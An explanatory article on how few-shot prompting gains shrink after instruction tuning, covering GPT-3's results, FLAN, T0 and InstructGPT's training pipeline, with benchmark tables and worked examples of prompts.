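# Few-shot prompting before and after instruction tuning: how much of a language model's behaviour comes from training and how much from the prompt

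## Few-shot prompts, base models and instruction tuning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text it starts from is called the prompt. To get a model to do a particular task, such as translating a sentence or classifying film reviews as positive or negative, its developers can train it further, or its users can write a prompt that makes the wanted answer a likely continuation. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples of the task, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Each solved example is called a shot, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot.

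The terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did many tasks much better with examples in the prompt than without. Later models, trained to follow instructions, often do the same tasks from a plain request, and adding examples then helps little or even lowers the score. Understanding why the benefit shrank would help show how much of a model's behaviour training determines and how much a prompt can still change.

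### One task, three prompts

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. A zero-shot request can take the form of a blank to fill in:

```
Review: The jokes land and the ending earns its tears.
Sentiment:
```

A bare instruction also contains no examples, but it asks for the answer in ordinary language:

```
Is this film review positive or negative?
The jokes land and the ending earns its tears.
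```

A three-shot prompt puts three solved cases before the new one:

```
Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted.
Sentiment: Positive
Review: The plot collapses after the first act.
Sentiment: Negative
Review: The jokes land and the ending earns its tears.
Sentiment:
```

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. Given the blank form, it may well produce "Positive", but "mixed", a score out of ten or a whole sentence of comment would also be plausible. When Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on tasks like this one in *Calibrate Before Use*, they avoided the problem by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels.

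The bare instruction is riskier because a base model may extend it instead of answering. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call this a completion trap and give examples from three model families. One prompt asked for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, a pre-medical student who works part-time while taking 15 credit hours. The base version of Qwen3-8B continued with a line about enticing donors. Llama-3.1-8B added another question about Clara, and Gemma-3-12B added what reads like marking guidance, with partial credit for ideas that might just work. The last two are plausible continuations of a worksheet containing that prompt, but they don't answer it.

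The three-shot prompt mostly removes this difficulty. After three completed pairs, "Positive" or "Negative" is by far the most likely next word, so predicting the next word amounts to doing the task. The examples also settle details that an instruction can leave open, such as which labels to use and whether to add an explanation. People need this kind of help too. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash leaves the format and contents unclear, so a zero-shot test can be unfairly hard.

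An instruction-tuned model would normally answer all three prompts, and the bare instruction is the form closest to its training. But when Cheng and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models an unfinished sentence to complete, instead of continuing it the models often replied as if to a chat message, commenting on the scene, offering to elaborate or asking what the user wanted.

### What a prompt changes and what training changes

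A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. If w stands for the weights, x for the new review and y for a possible answer, the model assigns y the probability P(y | x; w). Adding examples to the prompt changes this to P(y | examples, x; w), with the same weights. Further training instead changes the weights to w′, so the probability becomes P(y | x; w′).

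In-context learning is a change in a model's output caused by material in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The word "learning" can mislead, because the examples have no effect once they leave the prompt. Brown and colleagues chose the term to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. In the second case, the examples serve mainly as evidence of which task the user means.

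Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to follow requests. Türkoğlu (2026) stresses in *Large Language Models* that instruction tuning, unlike in-context learning, changes the model's weights. Each training pair shifts the weights slightly to make the good response more probable after the request, and the shifts persist for every later prompt. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the method under that name in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, where one sample instruction is to say whether a film review is positive or negative.

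Developers now build a model in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Pre-training, or next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of text, supplies most of the knowledge and general language ability, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models. Mid-training continues on a smaller and more selective mixture. Post-training is everything after the base model: instruction tuning, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. A model described as instruction-tuned today has usually been through several of these steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of work on the base model and about 9 on post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version of its model, whose data and code are all public.

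Base models and assistants are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Its base version has still only been trained to predict text, but some of that text consisted of requests with good responses. A recent base model may therefore follow an instruction without examples better than GPT-3 did in 2020, and "base" and "tuned" do not always mean the same thing in comparisons from different years.

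### Shot gain and two meanings of diminishing returns

Let A(k) be a model's accuracy on a task with k examples in the prompt. The shot gain is

G(k) = A(k) − A(0),

with the model and the task held fixed. The figures in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Accuracy in percent (invented) | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | G(16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 60 | 66 | 68 | 28 |
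| The same model after instruction tuning | 65 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 3 |

People use "diminishing returns" for two different patterns in such a table. The first is within the base model's row, where each further example helps the same model less. The first example adds 20 points, the next three add 2 points each, and the last twelve add 2 points between them. The second is the difference between the rows. After tuning, the whole curve is flatter, and the gain at 16 shots falls from 28 points to 3.

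The two have different causes and can occur separately. A base model can get nearly all its benefit from the first example without any tuning, and tuning can flatten a curve that was still rising. In the invented case, tuning alone raises the zero-shot score from 40 to 65, a gain of 25 points, compared with the 28 points that the base model gained from 16 examples. With 16 examples, both versions score 68, so tuning has raised accuracy only where the prompt had few or no examples.

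Measured curves show both patterns, though less neatly. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 71.6 percent on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, with no examples, and 93.3, 93.6 and 95.6 percent with one, four and eight. Almost all of the gain came from the first example. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that two Gemini models' scores on algebra problems levelled off at around 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, shows the flatter curve after tuning. Examples gave instruction-tuned models limited gains, while some base models improved by ten points or more.

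A shot gain can also be negative. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compares five deployed models at zero to eight examples, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best number of examples was eight for GPT-4o-mini and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 0.91 with none to 0.64 with two. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, but scored only 0.55 with eight. Results at one number of examples can therefore be a poor guide to results at others.

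Even for a single k, A(k) depends on which examples are in the prompt and in what order. Zhao and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 two film reviews as examples, one negative and one positive. The model scored 88.5 percent with the negative review first and 51.3 percent, about chance, with the positive review first. They traced much of this instability to the model's tendency to repeat labels that appear often in the prompt or near its end. A shot gain of a few points therefore means little unless the researchers have averaged over several sets of examples.

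### What a small gain can mean

Real results for the film-review task can be compared with the invented table. Wei and colleagues started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 51.0 percent on SST-2 with no examples, barely above guessing, and 92.3 percent with five. After instruction tuning, it scored 92.6 percent with no examples and 94.4 percent with 16. Examples added 41.3 points before tuning and 1.8 after, and tuning alone raised the score slightly more than the five examples had. The comparison is approximate because the base model could not use natural instructions well, so the two versions did not get identical prompts.

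Two details of that experiment limit what tuning can have contributed. Wei and colleagues had kept every sentiment task out of the tuning data for this test, so the model did not learn to sort reviews from that data. The base model had also already reached 92.3 percent with no change to its weights, so the ability was in place before tuning began. Without examples, the base model seems to have lacked an adequate indication of what to do with the text.

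A ceiling effect can explain part of the shrinkage. A model that already scores 92.6 percent on SST-2 can gain at most 7.4 points, whatever the examples do, and the best conventionally trained system that Wei and colleagues list for the task scored 97.5 percent.

Base models can also score so high without examples that adding them makes little difference. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports results for recent base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. By that generous standard, the base version of Qwen3-14B solved 97.7 percent of the problems without examples and 96.2 percent with them. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations where it had more room to improve, examples raised its score from 70.1 to 79.1. Similar scores with and without examples on an easy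 test are therefore weak evidence of how a model was trained. But high starting scores don't explain every case where examples fail to help, since examples lowered the MedCalc score of another base model, Smollm-3B, from 61.9 to 44.8.

Suppose the test is hard enough and a tuned model still gains only 3 points from the examples. Training may have fixed the behaviour, so that the model would give much the same answers whatever examples it read. Or the model may already understand the task from the instruction, which the examples only repeat. In that case, it might still readily follow different examples. An ordinary accuracy test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because its examples point to the answers a competent model would give anyway.

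To separate the effects of training and the prompt, we need examples that call for something the model would not otherwise do. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation from in-context steerability. Capability elicitation means using a prompt to bring out something the model can already do, such as recognising a favourable review. In-context steerability is how well a model uses the prompt to depart from its prior, meaning what it would expect or do before reading the examples. Predicting the verdicts of a particular viewer who loves slow films and hates happy endings would require steerability, because the model has to get that viewer's taste from the examples rather than from a general skill at judging sentiment.

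A model could need no help with the first task and still be either good or bad at the second. The gain from adding examples to the prompt on ordinary tests doesn't show which. A small gain could therefore mean that training has fixed the model's behaviour, or only that the model no longer needs to be told what the task is.

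## GPT-3: how accuracy rose with the number of examples

OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3 are a good baseline because the model had no instruction tuning and Brown and colleagues varied the number of examples systematically. They trained eight base models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (the model usually called GPT-3). They tested every model with no examples, with one, and with several, without changing the weights between tests. A prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

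How these scores changed with the number of examples still matters, although language models have improved so much since then that the scores themselves are out of date.

### Five tasks, five responses

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 175-billion-parameter model, with the number of examples in brackets. The last two columns are shot gains in percentage points.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain from one | Gain from several |
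|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 (15) | −3.7 | +10.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64) | +3.7 | +6.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 (64) | +10.9 | +27.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 (20) | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Symbol removal | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 (100) | +37.1 | +58.9 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the passage should end after one more word, so a base model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. In one example, a sentence about Alice going to visit her friend ends in a blank, followed by the answer "Bob". Fifteen such examples raised the score considerably, but a single one lowered it at all eight model sizes. Brown and colleagues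 suggest that the models may have needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

TriviaQA and WebQuestions both test factual knowledge without a reference text. The examples in the prompt were other questions with other answers, so they can hardly have supplied the missing facts. GPT-3 must already have learned many of the answers it failed to give on WebQuestions without examples, and its zero-shot score of 14.4 badly understated its factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspect that the WebQuestions questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

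Examples barely helped on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short story or a set of instructions. People score 95.6 percent, so the model had plenty of room to improve, and the scoring method is a more likely explanation. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed endings. A base model already predicts which continuation is most probable, so it had little to learn about the format from examples.

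Symbol removal is an artificial task that Brown and colleagues devised. The model sees a word with stray characters between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and has to recover "succession". Of the five tasks, this one had by far the largest gain.

### The SuperGLUE curve

SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one per test and 73.2 with 32. The first example added 10.7 points, and the next 31 added 4.3 in total, an average of about 0.14 each.

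Part of that first step is an artefact of one of the eight tests, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All eight models scored zero on it without examples, although guessing would give about 50 percent, so the fault probably lay in the prompt or the scoring. With one example GPT-3 scored 48.6, still no better than guessing, but this change alone raised the SuperGLUE average by 6.1 points. Without WiC, the first example adds 5.3 points and the next 31 add 3.9. The gains still slow after the first example, but less sharply than in the published averages.

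The curve flattens mostly within the first few examples. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per test to overtake BERT-Large, an older model that had trained on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples. The average then rose slowly up to 32 examples, beyond which more would not reliably fit in the prompt. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, found a very similar curve, steepest between zero and four examples, for DeBERTa, a model from the same year that learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. DeBERTa had no instruction tuning either, so diminishing returns within a single model don't depend on it.

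Accuracy also rose in different patterns across the tasks in the average. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the first example added 16.2 points and the other 31 added 0.8. On CommitmentBank, where the model decides whether a statement is true, false or neither given a text, the first example added 17.9 points and the rest added 17.8. One example can show only one of CommitmentBank's three labels, which may be why later examples kept helping.

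### Larger models usually gained more

Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this as a possible sign that larger models are better at learning from a prompt, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Results varied a lot between tasks, as these gains from adding examples to the prompt show for three of the eight models.

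| Gain from several examples, in points | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| TriviaQA | +2.8 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Symbol removal | +0.1 | +26.4 | +58.9 |

Larger models generally gained more from examples, including on symbol removal. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank examples that helped the largest model lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 20.7 points. On TriviaQA, however, the gain from examples fell by more than half between the two largest models. Few-shot accuracy rose from 57.5 to 71.2 percent, but zero-shot accuracy rose more, from 41.8 to 64.3 percent. A stronger base model can therefore gain less from examples, even without instruction tuning.

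Readers disagreed at the time about what this unevenness meant. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nostalgebraist argued that the average hid great variation between tasks and that the case for few-shot prompting at larger scale was weak. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same graphs, because several tasks that every smaller model had failed became possible at 175 billion parameters. The commenter saw this as evidence of a general ability emerging.

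Another commenter reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, with no further training. Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings of that task without success. If the report was right, a low few-shot score could be due to a poor prompt.

### Did the examples teach the task or identify it?

Brown and colleagues left this question open but thought the answer probably differed from task to task. They considered unscrambling words a good candidate for learning from scratch, but thought it clear that the ability to translate had to come from training.

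Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples mostly serve to locate a task among those the model has already learned. A handful of sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must be relying on vocabulary and grammar stored in its weights. If so, a well-worded prompt with no examples should work about as well. One of their prompts contained little more than the names of the two languages:

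```
French: [sentence to translate]
English:
```

The tests used two smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered as Babbage and Curie. The scores are in BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
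| Language names, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

Ten examples raised Curie's score by 9.2 points with OpenAI's wording, but by only 0.1 with the language names, because the zero-shot score was already high. The gain from adding examples therefore depends on the quality of the prompt without them, as well as on the model and the task. OpenAI's comparison also changed the format along with the number of examples. Its zero-shot prompt asked a question about the translation, while its few-shot prompts put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation.

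The failures without examples support the same interpretation. When Reynolds and McDonell used OpenAI's zero-shot wording, the model often didn't attempt a translation. Instead, it wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. A single example could also mislead the model. With the language-names prompt, adding one lowered Curie's score by 5.7 points, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content over into the next answer.

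The experiment was small, though. It tested translation in one direction between two languages, on two models whose sizes Reynolds and McDonell had to infer. On Babbage, the language-names prompt without examples scored lower than OpenAI's wording with ten, although a longer zero-shot prompt about a "masterful French translator" beat both with 26.5. None of the zero-shot prompts matched the 38.3 that OpenAI had published for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, and limits on OpenAI's service prevented Reynolds and McDonell from rerunning the test with that many examples. Some of the reruns they could do scored well below the published figures. OpenAI's one-shot prompt scored 24.1 on Curie against a published 31.4, so the ten-example score that the new prompt beat may have been too low.

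The results show that better wording can replace ten examples on a task the model already knows, but they don't rule out that examples sometimes teach the model something. Reynolds and McDonell proposed a more precise test, discarding the outputs where the model hadn't tried to translate and comparing the rest. They expected the scores with no examples and with 64 to become much more similar, but did not run the comparison.

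Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab later described a probabilistic version of the same idea. Let t stand for a task that the prompt might be calling for. The probability of an answer y to a new case x is then

P(y | examples, x) = Σ P(y | t, x) × P(t | examples, x),

with the sum running over all the tasks the model has learned. The examples leave the first factor alone, since the model's skill at each task stays the same. They change only the second, which is how strongly the prompt points to each task.

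This would explain why the curves flatten. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially gives translation a probability of 10 percent, and that each example is 20 times as likely if the task is translation as it would be otherwise. One example raises the probability to 69 percent, a second to 98 percent and a third to 99.9 percent, so further examples can barely raise it. Later experiments used wrong labels to test how much of the examples' content a model needs to identify the task.

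*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that, in later models, researchers can extract a vector (a list of numbers) from the model's internal activity while it processes a few-shot prompt. Inserting that vector while the same model processes a prompt without examples restores accuracy on the task. At least part of what the examples contribute therefore fits in one vector, which is some evidence that they mainly identify the task.

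Symbol removal is harder to explain this way. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn such tasks from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples and they were unlikely to occur in its training text. But the zero-shot prompt misdescribed the task as unscrambling letters into a word, when the letters were already in order and the model only had to remove the stray characters. The first example may have helped mainly by correcting that description. The next 99 added another 21.8 points, more than we'd expect if one example had made the task clear.

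Some tasks remained too hard for GPT-3 even with examples. With 100 examples in the prompt, it correctly restored 0.4 percent of words spelled backwards.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) offers a possible middle position. If a task had zero probability in training, a model can't pick it out from the tasks it has learned, but it may still be able to do it by combining smaller tasks it has learned. Deleting punctuation and spelling out a familiar word could be two of these smaller tasks, although nobody has shown that GPT-3 worked this way.

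For translation and factual questions, the examples probably raised accuracy mostly by showing which task to perform, because they contained too little information to teach the skill or the facts. Developers could therefore try to build the same help into the model's weights, as OpenAI did in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

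## FLAN and InstructGPT: training that replaced the examples

Wei and colleagues at Google published a test of this idea in 2021, the year before OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They suspected that GPT-3 did poorly without examples partly because a request on its own looked unlike the text it had learned to predict. If examples made up for that mismatch, tuning a model on many kinds of request might do so permanently. They called their tuned model FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. It is the 137-billion-parameter model that scored 92.6 percent on film reviews without examples, and it was tuned from Google's LaMDA-PT.

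### Rewriting datasets as instructions

Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each that turn its entries into requests in ordinary language. For example, if a translation dataset pairs "The dog runs." with "Le chien court.", a template might ask the model to translate the English sentence into French, with the French sentence as the response. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review with a given sentiment. If a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt listed them. Tuning took about 60 hours and used less than 2 percent as many steps as pre-training.

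To find out whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, Wei and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out a whole cluster at a time. Before testing on natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), for example, they removed every inference dataset from the tuning data, along with the paraphrase datasets, which they thought too similar. Each held-out cluster needed its own tuned model, so FLAN is a set of models with slightly different training.

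To test whether practice on many tasks would help even without instructions, Wei and colleagues tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs labelled only with the names of the task and dataset. On four held-out task clusters, the first averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, against 55.2 for FLAN. The instructions therefore accounted for a good part of the improvement.

### Zero-shot FLAN against few-shot GPT-3

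Without examples in its prompt, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10 of them. Wei and colleagues report large margins over few-shot GPT-3 on two inference tests (ANLI and RTE), the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, two sets of science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), and StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The FLAN figures are averages over all the instruction templates for a dataset, and the GPT-3 figures are Brown and colleagues' results as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists them.

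| Dataset | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 65.4 | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| ARC, harder set | 51.4 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze | 83.2 | 87.7 | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.3 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 |

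Tuning did not improve results on the last two tests. Both can be written as finishing a sentence or passage, which a base model already does, and Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant there. Across seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, FLAN beat its own base model on only three. Examples had also barely helped GPT-3 on HellaSwag. If examples and tuning both work mainly by identifying the task for the model, neither should help much when the task is simply to continue the text.

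The counts of 20 and 10 datasets slightly overstate FLAN's zero-shot performance. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues used the template that scored best on a separate set of labelled questions, so these "zero-shot" results relied on labelled examples to choose the prompt. The averages in the table avoid this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that FLAN and GPT-3 have different base models, trained on different text. On BoolQ, FLAN averaged 80.2 percent, but its base model, LaMDA-PT, had scored 81.0 before any tuning, so FLAN's win over GPT-3 on that dataset was not due to its instructions. FLAN's prompts also listed the possible answers, whereas Brown and colleagues usually scored GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities of answers that were not listed in the prompt. That difference may explain some of the gap on multiple-choice tests.

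### The same base model with examples and with tuning

Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT removes the first of these difficulties. The next table shows both models with and without examples. LaMDA-PT had up to 10 examples and FLAN up to 16, as many as would fit. TriviaQA and StoryCloze scores are percentages, and the translation score is in BLEU. WebNLG, where the model turns structured data into sentences, is scored with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

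| Task | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot | Shot gain before tuning | Shot gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | +36.7 | +2.2 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 | +27.5 | +2.5 |
| WebNLG | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 68.5 | +54.4 | +17.9 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 93.3 | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 | −0.6 | −3.5 |

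On TriviaQA, tuning and ten examples led to almost the same score. The tuning data for this test included no other general-knowledge quizzes, so LaMDA-PT, like GPT-3, must already have had most of the facts, and either method was enough to get it to answer with them. The results for French translation show the same pattern.

On WebNLG, by contrast, tuning recovered only about two thirds of what the examples had added, and the tuned model still needed examples to match the base model with examples. A few solved cases show the length and style expected, which an instruction to describe some data in words leaves open. Zero-shot FLAN's average ROUGE-1 score was lower than the few-shot base model's on all four of Wei and colleagues' data-to-text sets, although they describe it as comparable or better on a group of tasks that includes data-to-text.

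On ANLI and StoryCloze, tuning also produced gains that examples did not. Examples did not raise LaMDA-PT's ANLI score, while tuning on other tasks raised it by 8 points. Listing the answer options may explain part of this, but tuning clearly did more here than replace the examples.

### Examples still helped after tuning

Wei and colleagues also tested what examples add after instruction tuning. They put solved examples in both the tuning and test prompts, though examples for a held-out task appeared only at test time. Each prompt gave the instruction with every example and again with the new case.

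Adding examples to FLAN's prompts raised its average score in every cluster of tasks. The gains were largest for translation, general-knowledge questions and turning data into text, which have a wide range of possible answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help the model understand the form of the output. If so, examples were still useful with the first instruction-tuned models, but mostly to supply details that a one-sentence instruction had left out.

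Some datasets did not follow the overall trend in their cluster. On SNLI, another inference test, examples raised FLAN's average from 43.0 to 62.3 percent, but scores on all three rounds of ANLI fell by roughly 2 to 4 points. On MultiRC, a reading test with passages so long that only one example fitted, the score fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

Examples also made the exact wording of the instruction matter less. On CommitmentBank, FLAN's scores across the ten templates had a standard deviation of 14.7 points without examples and 4.4 points with seven, while the average rose from 64.1 to 82.6 percent. These figures are rough because CommitmentBank's test has only 56 questions, but the spread between templates shrank on average in every cluster. Adding examples can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost to a poorly worded instruction.

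### A second test with T0

Google's experiment left open whether the effect depended on its model or its templates. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested much the same method on T5, a public model with 11 billion parameters and a different design, and called the tuned model T0. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts and were encouraged to vary their style. One prompt was written as if by an administrator of the question site Quora asking whether to merge two questions.

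Webson and colleagues trained a single model, T0, without four kinds of task, then tested it on those tasks and reported its median score across all their prompts. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about one sixteenth the size. The two exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, where FLAN had also fallen short of GPT-3. On HellaSwag, removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median from 33.65 to 57.93 percent.

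T0 supports the finding that tuning improves zero-shot performance on new tasks, but Webson and colleagues did not compare T0 with few-shot GPT-3. They saw improvements at 3 billion parameters, whereas tuning had lowered the scores of Google's FLAN models on held-out tasks at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suspected that small models used up their capacity on the training tasks. Webson and colleagues suggest that T5's different pre-training and their more varied prompts may explain the difference, so the size at which tuning starts to help probably depends on both.

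### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. OpenAI instead started from its customers' requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a three-step process for which they hired about 40 contractors as labellers.

In the first step, labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 to produce them. This is instruction tuning, as in FLAN, but with human-written answers instead of rewritten datasets.

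The second step trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. Labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings, a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If a labeller preferred answer a to answer b, training reduced the quantity

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 1 in the scores means that the model gives a 73 percent chance of being the preferred answer, and a difference of 3 means 95 percent. Training pushes the two scores apart in the direction the labeller chose.

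The third step used reinforcement learning. The tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the training adjusted its weights to earn a higher value of

r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x; w) / P(y | x; w₁)],

where w stands for the current weights, w₁ for the weights at the start of this step and β is 0.02. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The main version of InstructGPT also continued to practise predicting ordinary text during this step, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered its scores on several standard tests.

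Some of the training prompts were themselves few-shot prompts. For the earliest models, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write instructions, each with several solved cases. An instruction with five solved cases yielded five training prompts, each of which showed four cases as examples and left the remaining one for the model to answer. InstructGPT was therefore trained to use examples as well as to work without them.

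### InstructGPT against few-shot GPT-3

Labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, the figure was 71 ± 4 percent. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

The few-shot prompt closed part of the gap. Labellers favoured InstructGPT by about 5.7 to 1 over plain GPT-3, and by about 2.4 to 1 over GPT-3 with the prompt. The remaining advantage came from training that this prompt could not match. Ouyang and colleagues found the same order in their wider comparison, where plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with the prompt did better, the model from the first training step did better still, and the models that had also had reinforcement learning did best.

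The few-shot prompt, unlike those Brown and colleagues used, was a single fixed text placed before every customer's request, whatever the task, to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for candidates, and the team kept the one the reward model scored highest. The 71 percent therefore measures tuning against one general-purpose prompt that took little effort to find. It doesn't measure how InstructGPT would compare with GPT-3 given several solved examples of each customer's own task.

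The test prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. Some of their illustrative prompts of this kind contain solved cases of the task, such as companies followed by their industries. The preference for InstructGPT seems to have held even on prompts that users had designed for a base model.

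### Shot gains on standard tests

Ouyang and colleagues also tested both models on academic benchmarks, with and without examples. RTE is one of the inference tests also used to evaluate FLAN. QuAC and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and answers are scored from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with a reference answer. The other scores are percentages. The gains from adding examples are calculated from the unrounded scores.

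| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Shot gain | InstructGPT, zero-shot | InstructGPT, few-shot | Shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 89.8 | 94.4 | +4.6 | 90.0 | 93.8 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 79.1 | +1.0 | 80.7 | 82.0 | +1.3 |
| RTE | 56.3 | 61.4 | +5.1 | 66.8 | 76.5 | +9.7 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.4 | +2.8 | 41.6 | 47.0 | +5.4 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 35.3 | +7.7 | 15.2 | 33.3 | +18.1 |

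FLAN's tuning had mostly shrunk the gain from adding examples, but with InstructGPT the gain was larger after tuning on four of the five tests, and on six of the eight for which Ouyang and colleagues report both scores. The RTE figures rest on only 277 questions and could easily be off by several points. On DROP, which has more than 9,000 questions, tuning cut the zero-shot score nearly in half, and four worked passages brought it almost back to GPT-3's level. The model had evidently kept the ability to answer. One plausible explanation is that InstructGPT, trained to please human readers, wrote fuller answers than the scoring allowed for, and the examples showed it how short its answers should be.

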